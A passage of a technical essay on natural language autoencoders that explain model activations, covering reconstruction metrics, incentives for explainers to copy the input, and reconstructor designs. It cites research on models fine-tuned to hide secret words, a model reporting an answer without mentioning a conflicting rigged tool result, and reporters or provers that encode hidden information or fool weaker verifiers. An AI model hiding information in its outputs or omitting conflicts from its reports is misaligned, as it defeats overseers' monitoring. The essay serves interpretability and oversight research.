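Measures based on reconstruction can also miss false explanations, because a false text can identify an activation as well as a true one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of explanations that say the model believes it is being tested. The activation might instead encode that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. If these properties occur together in the training data, a reconstructor can learn to map each of the three descriptions to the same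 vector, and all three would receive the same score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and found that, on average, removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones. The effect was noisy within single texts, so a high score is only weak evidence that any particular claim is true.

### The best explanation of 4 × 7 for four readers

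Suppose the input is "4 * 7 =" and the activation holds the operands 4 and 7 and their product, 28. A strong reader, such as a copy of the target model, can multiply. A weak reader can copy a number from a text into the right place in the vector, but can't multiply. The table gives the shortest explanation each reader would need to rebuild the whole activation.

| | Without the input | With the input |
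|---|---|---|
| Strong reader | "4 * 7" | nothing |
| Weak reader | "4, 7, 28" | "28" |

To score these, we assume that each number accounts for a third of the variance and that the weak reader uses the average for any number it lacks.

An ordinary NLA is in the top left cell. The explanation "4 * 7" gets an FVE of 1 because the reader does the multiplication itself, so adding "28" would use more tokens without raising the FVE. "28" alone would get a lower FVE, since the operands might have been 4 and 7, 7 and 4, or 2 and 14.

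Given the input, the strong reader reaches an FVE of 1 without any explanation. Every explanation then scores the same, including an empty one, so the explainer gets no training signal. This is the zero gain from the proof, in an example small enough to check by hand.

With the weak reader that lacks the input, adding "28" to the explanation does raise the FVE by a third, but adding either operand raises it just as much. An explainer with room for two numbers could therefore quote the operands from the question and leave out the product without lowering its score.

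Only the weak reader with the input rewards "28" and nothing else. Its score starts at two thirds, because it can copy the 4 and the 7 from the input. Repeating the question doesn't change the score, and "28" raises it to 1. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same theory to test datasets, states the general principle that a feature computed from the input can't contain new information but can make the existing information more usable.

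This works only because the activation holds the product. If the model had not yet multiplied the numbers at this layer, including "28" in the explanation would not improve the reconstruction. So for a person who has the input, "28" is evidence that the model had already done the multiplication, just as "7" would be evidence that it had done the addition in (3 + 4) × 2.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The transcript alone didn't show when the model had calculated this answer, but the NLA's explanations suggested that it had done so before the tool ran and then relied on the stored result. An independent method, which traces how features inside the model influence its output, supported this account.

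Real readers are harder to sort into strong and weak. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the native language of an essay's writer and the period of a piece of old prose. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question, the model was more accurate from NLA explanations of a few of the text's activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the same explanations would have helped it less.

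The comparison doesn't show how much the explanations add to the text, because Qwen3-8B got either the text or the explanations, never both. The model may also have been able to judge the attributes from the text without using that ability when asked, since Bazzani and Mossing chose attributes that a chat assistant probably hasn't been trained to report.

A reconstructor deliberately made too weak to multiply may also be unable to recognise sarcasm, or even the topic of a paragraph. It will then reward explanations that mention the sarcasm or the topic, even though both might be obvious to a person with the input. A weak reconstructor is useful only to the extent that the things it can't work out are also things a person couldn't tell from the text, above all what the model itself has computed.

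### A working formula for the gain

The conditional measure translates easily into FVE. Let F0 be the FVE of a reconstructor that gets the input and no explanation, the input-only baseline, and let F1 be the FVE of a reconstructor that gets both. As shares of the total variance, the errors they leave are 1 − F0 and 1 − F1. The gain over the input is the share of the baseline's error that the explanation removes:

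gain = ((1 − F0) − (1 − F1)) / (1 − F0) = (F1 − F0) / (1 − F0)

A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a gain of 1 means it supplied everything the input-only reconstructor was missing. For the weak reader of "4 * 7 =", F0 is two thirds. An explanation that repeats the question has a gain of 0, and the explanation "28" has a gain of 1. The numerator, F1 − F0, is the conditional usable information divided by the total variance of the activations.

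The measured gain can be negative, even though in theory it can't be for the best function a reader could use. Training doesn't always find that function, and a reconstructor that has learned to rely on explanations will do worse than the baseline when an explanation misleads it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can also be negative for a single example, when the reader would have done better to ignore what it was given.

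The two reconstructors must have the same capacity and equally thorough training. Suppose a small one reaches an F0 of 0.5 from the input, and a large one reaches an F1 of 0.7 from the input and a worthless explanation, only because it uses the input better. The formula would then give a gain of 0.4 for the explanation. Both scores should also come from documents that neither reconstructor saw in training.

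Dividing by 1 − F0 makes the result easy to read but magnifies measurement error when the baseline is nearly perfect. With an F0 of 0.98, an error of 0.005 in F1 shifts the gain by 0.25. The division also hides the absolute size of the improvement. Going from 0.20 to 0.40 and going from 0.90 to 0.925 both give a gain of 0.25, though the first improvement is eight times as large. A gain means little unless F0, F1 and the type of reconstructor are reported with it, and gains measured with different reconstructors aren't directly comparable.

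Bazzani and Mossing report scores of 0.64 and 0.80 for two reconstructors, one that saw only 12 tokens of text and one that saw only explanations. This is baselined probing, so the scores don't measure how much an explanation adds for a reader that already has the text. With 0.64 as F0 and 0.80 as F1, the formula would give 0.16 / 0.36, or about 0.44, but this is not evidence that the explanation removed 44 per cent of the remaining error.

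The figures do support a weaker conclusion if we assume that the two reconstructors were equally capable and equally well trained. A reconstructor with access to both sources could then ignore the 12 tokens and still reach 0.8, so the gain over those tokens would be at least 0.44. The same relation holds for RoBERTa, where the conditional figure is higher than the baselined one at every layer in the table. But the two reconstructors were trained very differently, so they may not have been equally good.

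Even a true gain of 0.44 over a baseline that includes only the last 12 tokens might come largely from quoting the input. The contexts in these experiments ran to as many as 300 tokens, so an explanation could produce the whole gain by conveying earlier text. To rule that out, the baseline has to include the entire input. But if the reconstructor is still a good copy of the target model, F0 would then be close to 1, leaving almost no error for any explanation to remove.

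## Giving the reconstructor the input

An explainer that repeats the input scores well because the reconstructor doesn't otherwise see it. The most direct remedy is to give the reconstructor all or part of the input along with the explanation. Repeating that text then adds nothing new, so only other content can lower the error.

Nobody appears to have published an NLA whose reconstructor reads the input. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) comes closest with Flow-NLA, whose reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation together with the explanation. The rest of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, older work on compression, and one study that trained an NLA on differences between activations.

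### Why changing only the reward does nothing

A cheaper idea is to leave the reconstructor as it is and reward the explainer only for its improvement over the input-only baseline. Let e₀ be the squared error that an input-only predictor makes on one activation, and let e(z) be the error of the reconstruction from explanation z. The new reward would be

r(z) = e₀ − e(z)

Under GRPO this produces the same training as before. GRPO compares explanations of the same activation with one another, and e₀ is the same for all of them. If ē is the average error in the group, the amount by which an explanation beats the group's average reward is

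(e₀ − e(z)) − (e₀ − ē) = ē − e(z)

and e₀ has cancelled. Take four explanations with errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and suppose the input-only error is 0.40. The new rewards are 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20. Measured from their average, they are −0.05, 0, 0 and 0.05, exactly what the plain errors would have given.

Using the gain over the input as the reward fails as well. For a single activation the gain is (e₀ − e(z)) / e₀, which only adds a division by e₀. The usual version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which undoes the rescaling. If the reward is the logarithm of the error, dividing the error by e₀ only subtracts another constant, log e₀. At most, rescaling shifts the balance between reconstruction and the KL penalty for quotations and descriptions alike.

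This problem affects any method that trains by making rewarded outputs more probable, not just GRPO. The probabilities of all possible explanations of an activation must sum to 1, so a bonus that every explanation receives can't, on average, make one more likely at the expense of another.

The input-only score is still worth computing as a measurement. But the supplied text can affect what the explainer learns only by changing how the reconstructor uses explanations, so that explanations of the same activation rank in a different order.

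### Reading the text and the explanation together

Write c for the supplied text, which may be the whole input or part of it. In the simplest design the reconstructor reads both c and the explanation, and training minimises

L_joint = E ‖h − R(c, z)‖²

A reconstructor that is given the input c is like the weak reader of "4 * 7 =" that already has the question, so it learns something from "28" but nothing from the operands. This setup needs little new machinery, because the reconstructor already reads the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a builder could put c in that prompt before the explanation. If c comes first, the reconstructor only has to process it once to score a whole group of explanations, because later tokens don't affect earlier ones.

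A full-size copy of the target model hardly needs an explanation once it has the whole input, so the builder has to supply only part of the input or use a weaker reconstructor.

This design also removes the reward for restating the text but doesn't penalize an explainer that does so when it has room to spare. After a warm start on summaries of the input, the KL penalty would even encourage the explainer to keep restating it. A length limit would discourage repetition because the repeated text would take up room needed for other information. Warm-start examples that leave out whatever c contains would also discourage it, but someone would have to write them, and the current examples come from a model that sees only the text.

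### Rebuilding only the residual

The second design separates the two sources. The builder first trains a predictor P to guess the activation from c alone and then freezes it. The explanation has to account for the residual, the part that P got wrong:

L_residual = E ‖(h − P(c)) − R(z)‖²

The rebuilt activation is P(c) + R(z). This lets us compute the gain over the input directly from the loss, as 1 − L_residual / E ‖h − P(c)‖². Because P is fixed after setting the baseline, it can't improve later and absorb gains that should be credited to the explanation.

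R doesn't see c, which is a weakness because the residual may make no sense without it. Suppose c contains one of two yes-or-no questions, while the model's answer depends on text before c. For the first question, the activation is (1, 0) if the model's answer is yes and (−1, 0) if it is no. For the second, it is (0, 1) for yes and (0, −1) for no. All four cases are equally likely.

P is given the question but not the answer, so its best guess is (0, 0) and the residual is the whole activation. In the joint design, the explanation "yes" reduces the error to zero. In the residual design, "yes" could mean (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the best guess is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The explainer can remove that error only by adding which question was asked. The residual design therefore still rewards restating the input wherever the reconstructor needs it to interpret the rest of the explanation.

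The builder must also choose whether to give the explainer the original activation or only the residual. Giving it only the residual would make the predictable text harder to recover and quote. In either case, the residuals should probably keep their original lengths. Current NLAs rescale every activation to length 1, but a short residual means that P was nearly right, and rescaling it would make the explainer account for what may be mostly noise.

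### Explaining the difference between two activations

In a third design the pair explains the difference between two activations, Δ = h₁ − h₂:

L_difference = E ‖Δ − R(z)‖²

Here the explainer receives only Δ, not either activation on its own. If two models process the same text, everything they represent in the same way cancels. When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, the original acts as the predictor P. Although it has the full input and is not weakened, it still leaves a residual because it lacks the fine-tuning.

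Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the NLAs that Anthropic's team released for four open models. The explainers in these NLAs had been trained only on whole activations. The researchers first checked whether subtracting a vector removes anything from the explanation. Following a well-known test of word vectors, they added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in king − man + woman, and looked for the fourth word, "queen", in the explanation.

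At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of explanations named the fourth word, depending on the model. One of the two added words appeared in 27 to 34 per cent of explanations and the other in 45 to 78 per cent. The subtracted word almost never appeared, which is encouraging for the residual design too, because it suggests that subtracting content from the vector also removes it from the text.

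Next they took 20 fine-tuned versions of each model, each trained to hide a different secret word, and generated explanations of how each version's activations differed from the original model's on prompts unrelated to the word. For most versions, the explanations mentioned the right word considerably more often than the explanations for other versions did. The results were clearest at positions before the user's prompt, in the system prompt and the markers around it. At positions inside the user's prompt, the word usually appeared for fewer than 30 per cent of the differences, even when each difference had four explanations.

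For models fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, the explainer still typically began its explanations of the difference with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent that had to work out what the fine-tuning had done tended to mistake these labels for the main signal. Its reports averaged 2.67 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.18 when it used activation oracles and 3.55 when it used a method designed for activation differences. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80.

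Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained two of the NLAs further, directly on differences, using six of the secret words and a larger set of word analogies. On seven words held out for testing, the share of explanations that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, while mentions of the other words mostly stayed below 2 per cent. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

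These gains can't be credited to reconstruction alone, because the reward also included a bonus for naming the target word. The researchers tried bonuses of 0.5, 1 and 2 but not 0, so the results don't separate the two effects. Because of the cancellation described above, the bonus has an effect only when some explanations in a group earn it and others don't. The researchers therefore trained at positions where the explainer already found the word some of the time.

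Their reward depended only on the direction of the difference, so a small shift counted as much as a large one. On neutral prompts, the secret-word training moved Qwen2.5-7B's activations by a median of 0.088 of the variance between ordinary prompts, compared with 0.300 on prompts that asked for the word.

The design's main limit is that it can show what fine-tuning changed, but not what a model ordinarily computes. If two versions of a model both work out 491 before running a rigged tool, their activations would be nearly the same, and the difference between them wouldn't contain the 491.

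### How much to supply

A good rule is to give the reconstructor what the reader of the explanation will also have. In practice, the reconstructor's strength forces a compromise, and builders of sparse autoencoders have already tried some of the possible compromises.

The least one can supply is the last token. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that a widely used sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small spent much of its dictionary on the text itself. They estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of its features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70 per cent common pairs. Their remedy was a lookup table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary:

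ĥ = W f(h) + b + T(t)

Here f(h) holds the strengths of the active features, W holds their directions, b is a constant vector, and T(t) is the table's entry for the current token t. Each entry starts as the activation the target model computes for its token with no text before it. This is the residual design with a one-token c, except that training updates the table along with the features.

At the same reconstruction quality, the new autoencoders needed about 25 per cent fewer active features. They also reached the ordinary version's final scores six to ten times faster. On the larger model Pythia 1.4B, replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the model's prediction error by 4.5 per cent at layer 12 with the table and by 7.6 per cent without it. At layer 20 the increases were 12.1 and 15.5 per cent. Limited computing power cut training short for all of these runs.

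How the autoencoders used the freed capacity is more interesting for an NLA. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm scored features from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of autoencoder and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. They scored only 20 features per autoencoder and warn against reading much into the numbers. Still, we would hope for the same shift in an explainer that no longer has to name the last token.

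If the reconstructor is given only the last token, the explainer can still quote everything before it. The reconstructor could instead be given the last k tokens. Bazzani and Mossing trained a 12-token reconstructor with an FVE of 0.64, which leaves 36 per cent of the variance for explanations to account for. That should be plenty for training, and their reconstructor could serve as the predictor P without modification.

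A builder can measure how F0 rises with k before training any explainer, since each value of k requires only one supervised run. But unless k covers the full input, the explainer is still rewarded for guessing the text just outside the window.

The builder could also give the reconstructor the target model's earlier activations instead of text. Activations at neighbouring positions have a lot in common. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding the features active a few tokens earlier can reduce a sparse autoencoder's error on the current activation, and that shuffling those earlier features eliminated this effect.

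*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this overlap, called Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a predictable part, built from earlier activations, and a novel part, which it must describe with a short list of features. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed about as well as the best ordinary sparse autoencoder, and both explained 79 per cent of the variance on web text. The prediction module trained alone explained 29 per cent of the variance on stories, 40 per cent on web text and 33 per cent on code.

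They also report a much higher figure, that 500 earlier activations account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. That figure comes from finding the combination of earlier activations that best matches the current one, which a reconstructor can't do because it doesn't have the current activation. The full method also uses the current activation to help select the earlier ones. If an NLA copied this selection step, its reconstructor would get information about the activation that didn't come through the explanation, and its input-only baseline would be too high.

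The predictable part contained much of the model's interpretation of the text so far. In stories, it tracked which event a passage belonged to. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb, it linked the words according to the correct reading. The novel part mostly reflected sudden changes. An explanation that leaves out the predictable part could therefore omit what an auditor often wants to know.

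In the transcript where Claude Opus 4.6 switched to Russian, explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer. If the reconstructor had the earlier activations, mentioning Russian would help it only where the idea first arose. The person reading the transcript has the text but not those activations, so the text is usually better to supply. Supplying earlier activations makes sense when the aim is to find where something changed.

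Giving the same material to the explainer instead has a different effect. In one variant, Bazzani and Mossing gave the explainer a learned weighted average of all earlier activations and did not change what the reconstructor received. The explanations became better evidence of when a piece of prose was written, while results on the other evaluations stayed about the same. The explainer had more information to report, but it still had to convey everything the reconstructor needed, including the text.

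### How short the message could be

Information theory puts a lower limit on the message that a receiver needs when it already has something related. Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv proved the result in 1976. A sender sees h, and the receiver has c, which the sender does not see. The fewest bits per activation that let the receiver rebuild h with an average error of at most D is

R(D) = min [ I(h; u) − I(c; u) ]

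The minimum is over all messages u that the sender can compute from h alone and that, combined with c, let the receiver reconstruct h with error D. The first term is the information that the message carries about the activation. The second is the part of that information that c already reveals, which the sender doesn't have to send. If c is the whole input, R(D) is zero, for the same reason that conditional mutual information is.

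Like the explainer, the sender in this result isn't given the input. When h and c are jointly Gaussian and the error is squared distance, the sender needs no more bits than it would if it could see c. So in principle the explainer doesn't have to read the input to know what to leave out. There may also be a reason to withhold the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an explainer with only one activation is less able to draw further inferences of its own, which a reader would mistake for the target model's.

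Messages this short can be unreadable, however. Suppose the sender has a three-bit number and the receiver has a copy in which at most one bit is wrong. The sender can correct the copy with a two-bit message that picks out one of four pairs: 000 and 111, 001 and 110, 010 and 101, or 011 and 100. The numbers in a pair differ in all three bits, so only one of them can be within one bit of the receiver's copy. The receiver can therefore recover the number exactly, but someone without the copy can't tell which of the two it is. An explainer under strong pressure to be brief could drift towards the same kind of code, in text whose ordinary meaning is irrelevant to the reconstruction.

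Networks that learn to communicate tend to send little more information than the receiver needs. *Entropy Minimization in Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov et al., 2020) trained pairs of networks to solve tasks by passing discrete symbols. In one task, the sender saw an eight-bit number and the receiver already had some of its bits. As the receiver was given more of the bits, the information in the messages fell towards the minimum the receiver still needed. Those networks were trained from scratch, whereas an explainer starts as a language model trained to summarise, so it may not drop redundant information as readily.

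### When the reconstructor ignores the explanation

Giving the reconstructor too much causes the opposite failure, known in variational autoencoders as posterior collapse. These models compress an image or a text into a short code and rebuild it with a decoder, and training penalizes information in the code. Some decoders are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each piece of the output from the pieces before it. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) observes that when such a decoder is a recurrent network, the code usually goes completely unused. The decoder predicts well enough from the earlier pieces alone, so training favors a code that carries no information.

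The same work uses this effect by letting the decoder see only a small neighbourhood. The code then leaves out what the decoder can predict from nearby pieces and carries the large-scale structure. Giving a reconstructor the last k tokens follows the same reasoning, with k chosen to cover what a reader doesn't need to be told.

An NLA's training objective does not directly penalize information in the explanation, but training could still collapse. Early on, the explanations are poor and the supplied text is reliable, so the reconstructor learns to depend on the text. All explanations in a group then earn nearly the same reward. Since GRPO usually divides by the spread of the rewards, it magnifies the remaining differences, many of which are noise. The explainer therefore doesn't improve, and the reconstructor keeps relying on the text.

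The headline score would not show any of this. If the reconstructor reaches an FVE of 0.95 from the input text alone, the pair can score 0.95 with worthless explanations. When a variational autoencoder collapses, the measured information in its code usually falls to almost nothing. For an NLA, the simplest check is to give the reconstructor the correct input text with an explanation of a different activation. If the error hardly rises, the reconstructor is not using the explanation. It also helps to record the spread of rewards within each group, because that spread shrinks before anything else looks wrong.

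The usual remedies in variational autoencoders are to hide part of the decoder's own context during training, to phase in the penalty on the information in the code, or to exempt a minimum amount of that information from the penalty. The first applies most directly here. A builder could withhold c for, say, one activation in ten, so that the reconstructor still has to use the explanations. But training would again reward quoting the input for those activations, so a tenth of the updates would push the explainer back towards quoting.

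*Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) adds a second loss that the code must satisfy without the powerful decoder. The code therefore always contains something useful, and the paper shows that even an unlimited decoder does better when it uses the code. The residual design gives similar protection. Its R receives only the explanation, so R can't lower the error by ignoring it, but R can still fail to learn if the residual is too small or too noisy.

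The same paper argues that without such an addition, the code gets used only if the decoder's capacity is sufficiently restricted. An NLA that gives the whole input to a full-size reconstructor violates this condition about as badly as possible, because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the network that produced the activation.

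## Making the reconstructor smaller

A builder can give the reconstructor the whole input but limit its capacity (the complexity of the functions it can compute), so that it needs the explanation for conclusions it can no longer derive from the input alone.

No published work appears to vary the size of an NLA's reconstructor while keeping everything else the same. *Understanding Confabulation* measured four NLAs, for target models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the smallest, 92.6 per cent of the explanations' assertions had no support in the source text or contradicted it, compared with about 76 per cent in the two largest. But the target, explainer and reconstructor all grow together, so the improvement could come from a better explainer or an easier target. The case for a smaller reconstructor therefore relies on argument and related research.

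### What a weaker reconstructor can't do

Suppose the input is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The target model computes Texas by layer 8 and Austin by layer 16, and the activation comes from layer 20. A reconstructor that copies all 20 layers will compute both answers if it reads the same sentence, so including "Austin" in the explanation doesn't help it. If the copy is cut off after layer 12, it will compute Texas but not Austin. Including "Austin" then lowers the reconstruction error, so training rewards the explainer for doing so.

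Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems immediately, with no written working, and checked whether the explanations named a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. The explanations got better at this early in training and then worse, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the decline may occur because the technique contributes too little to reconstruction. A strong reconstructor might also infer the technique from a rough guess at the problem, so that naming it wouldn't improve reconstruction. They didn't test whether a weaker reconstructor would reverse the decline.

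A weaker reconstructor also understands explanations less well. An explanation might say that the model considered Houston, the bigger city, but settled on Austin. To use that information, the reconstructor has to distinguish the accepted answer from the rejected one. If it detects only that the text mentions two cities, FVE falls, and the explainer earns the same reward whichever city it calls the answer, so training does not encourage it to preserve the distinction.

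Even a full-size reconstructor has trouble with details like this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested one released NLA by measuring how close the reconstructor's output came to the true activation for different texts. The NLA's own explanation gave a closer reconstruction than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent explanation with one claim changed to something false, the NLA's own explanation was closer only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance. A smaller reconstructor would presumably do no better.

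Some information earns nothing at any size. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* proves this for activations and reconstructions of length 1. Let μ(z) be the average of all the activations that explanation z could describe. The lowest expected error that any reconstructor can reach is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

An explanation can reduce the reconstruction error only by changing the average of the activations that remain possible. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of them, but the remaining two still average to zero, so the best error is 2 with or without the explanation. A bigger reconstructor won't necessarily recover subtle content that is missing from the explanations.

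### Why copying can still pay

Making the reconstructor smaller doesn't remove the reward for copying if the reconstructor still lacks the input. In the 4 × 7 example, quoting an operand then received as much reward as stating the product. With longer texts, quoting may receive more.

Suppose the explainer is limited to 20 tokens, a small reconstructor sees only the explanation, and stating the model's conclusion takes 10 tokens.

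| Explanation | FVE without the input |
|---|---|
| The last 20 tokens of the input | 0.50 |
| The last 10 tokens and the conclusion | 0.48 |
| The conclusion alone | 0.06 |

A message that only quotes the input still scores higher than one that also states the conclusion, even though the reconstructor can't work out the conclusion itself. Quoting 10 tokens scores 0.42. Adding the conclusion raises that to 0.48, while quoting 10 more tokens raises it to 0.50. If the reconstructor already had those 20 tokens, it would start at 0.50. Quoting them would then add nothing, and stating the conclusion might raise the score to 0.56.

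Making the reconstructor extremely small could even strengthen the incentive to copy the input. The easiest information to extract from a text is which words it contains, and activations hold a lot of information about recent words, as Dooms and Wilhelm's single-token features suggest.

A builder could check this with little compute by training Bazzani and Mossing's 12-token reconstructor at several smaller sizes. If a two-layer version scored nearly as well as theirs, making the reconstructor smaller would do little to discourage quotation.

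### Ways to limit the reconstructor

A builder can reduce capacity in several ways, and each takes away something different.

| Limit | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer layers | Long chains of inference | Word meanings and short inferences |
| A smaller model | Knowledge and skill in general | Basic reading ability, down to some size |
| An unrelated model | The built-in match between a text and the target model's state | Most of the target model's inferences, if the new model is strong |
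| Low-rank adapters | Large changes during training | Everything the starting model could already do |
| Frozen weights | Adaptation to the explainer's habits | Everything the starting model could already do |
| A linear readout of word counts | Word order and all inference | Links between single words and directions |

The number of layers is the easiest limit to adjust, and a reconstructor with fewer layers also takes less compute to train. But layer count is only a rough guide to ability, because a 12-layer reconstructor could learn to find Austin in fewer steps than the target model takes.

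A smaller model's narrower activations can limit FVE regardless of how well the model interprets the explanation. Qwen3-0.6B has activations with 1,024 entries, while those of Qwen3-8B have 4,096. If a learned affine map converts one into the other, every reconstruction lies in a space of at most 1,024 dimensions. FVE then can't exceed the share of variance that the best 1,024 dimensions capture, however good the explanation is. A builder can calculate this ceiling in advance with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If the ceiling is too low, a small nonlinear network can replace the affine map.

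Low-rank adapters keep the original weights fixed and train a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 correction has about 524,000 trainable numbers, or 3 per cent of the full 16.8 million. The low rank restricts only what training can change. Chalnev's reconstructor used adapters of this rank, and the explainer still learned to guess the input, because the underlying model could already turn text into the right kind of activation.

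Freezing the weights has the same weakness. A frozen copy of the target model may even favour imitation over description. The sentence "the model has added three and four" puts the copy in the state of a model reading about addition, which differs from the state of a model doing the sum, and a frozen copy can't learn to convert the first state into the second. Freezing does stop the reconstructor from learning a private code, so it makes more sense for a small or unrelated model.

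An extreme case is a reconstructor that assigns one vector to each word and adds the vectors. It would produce the same activation for "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", so the explainer would get no extra reward for getting the lender right.

Chalnev proposed using a separate generative model of activations as the reconstructor, instead of a fine-tuned version of the target model. Such a model learns which activations are likely, and might make guessing the input less effective. Chalnev wasn't sure this would help, and didn't see how to make the model respond to text without recreating the problem. This doubt seems justified, because any model good enough to understand a rich explanation can probably also learn what activation a quoted passage produces.

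Using a close relative of the target model would change even less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model, although they didn't study this carefully.

Flow-NLA comes close to Chalnev's proposal. Its reconstructor learns the range of activations that fit an explanation by using the explanation to remove noise from a corrupted activation. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" can now earn a reward, because it rules out vertical candidates that the noisy activation leaves open. On three target models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, and unsupported claims grew less than with ordinary training. But its test for unsupported claims counts anything stated in the source as supported, including a verbatim quotation, so a good result doesn't show that the explainer copies less.

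### Training a reporter for another AI

The idea of judging explanations by their use to a limited machine predates NLAs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described a related problem. In its main example, an AI predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show. If a thief takes the diamond and fools the camera, the predicted video looks normal, but the AI may have inferred that the diamond is gone.

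The aim is to train a reporter, a model that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about what really happened. The reporter may instead learn to give the answers a person would infer from the video. Much like an explainer that repeats the input, it would then tell the person nothing they couldn't have seen for themselves.

The Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, about half of the winning proposals trained the reporter to be useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI had to guess the first AI's activations from the reporter's answers, as a reconstructor does.

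The Center considers this strategy most plausible when the second AI has limited computing power. A dishonest reporter could treat the activations as random numbers and use them to pick one of many stories that fit the video. The story would then contain information about the activations, but the second AI would have to work backwards from the story to the numbers to extract it. A powerful AI might be able to do that, but a limited one would get more from an honest answer.

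The Center's first counterexample is a code that even a limited AI can read. The reporter could hide information in the phrasing of its answers without changing their meaning, or answer arbitrarily wherever people don't know the truth. Several proposals tried to prevent this by removing differences in wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another.

The second counterexample defeats those fixes. A reporter could encode information in its answers about facts that the other answers don't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions would rule out the moon example but not every case, because when tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place. The Center considers it a substantial extra assumption that an efficient code of this kind exists, and it awarded prizes to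 proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

A capacity limit on an NLA's reconstructor can therefore block one shortcut but not another. Running a large model on a quoted passage takes a lot of computation, but looking up the meaning of an odd phrase takes very little. As the reconstructor gets smaller, a simple code may become the easier way to raise the score.

### Evidence from small verifiers and small networks

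The most encouraging result comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen, Harri Edwards and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether each solution was correct.

The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played the helpful role and with wrong solutions when it played the sneaky role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on solutions of both kinds and repeated the process over several rounds.

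Over these rounds, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. When the researchers instead trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many errors checking them. But the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone.

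This supports the idea that writing for a weak reader can also help people. But the verifier had two advantages that an ordinary reconstructor lacks. It could see the problem as well as the solution, like the weak reader with the input in the 4 × 7 example. It also learned from known correct answers and deliberate attempts to fool it, while a reconstructor learns only from activations and gets no false explanations to reject. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that a smaller reconstructor would be enough by itself.

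Research on networks that invent their own languages suggests that a reconstructor can be made too small. In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (2020), Cinjon Resnick, Abhinav Gupta, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained one network to encode data as a string of bits and another to rebuild the data from that string. They varied the capacity of the networks and the number of bits available.

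They wanted to know when the messages would become compositional, meaning that parts of a message stand for parts of its subject, as words do in a sentence. They expected this only within a certain range of network capacity. Networks with less capacity couldn't learn a systematic language, and networks with more could memorize a separate code for every case.

They found evidence for the lower limit but none for the upper one. Networks that were too small failed to learn a compositional language, but extra capacity did not make the languages less compositional. These networks were tiny and began with no language, so the result may not apply to an explainer that already writes English. Still, it counts against assuming that shrinking the reconstructor will automatically make messages clearer.

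### Weak and strong readers as measuring tools

Researchers who train probes have had a similar debate about capacity. If a probe can predict a word's part of speech from an activation, the activation may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task on its own.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (John Hewitt and Percy Liang, 2019) proposed a way to distinguish what a representation encodes from what the probe learns itself. Hewitt and Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorizing which label belongs to which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

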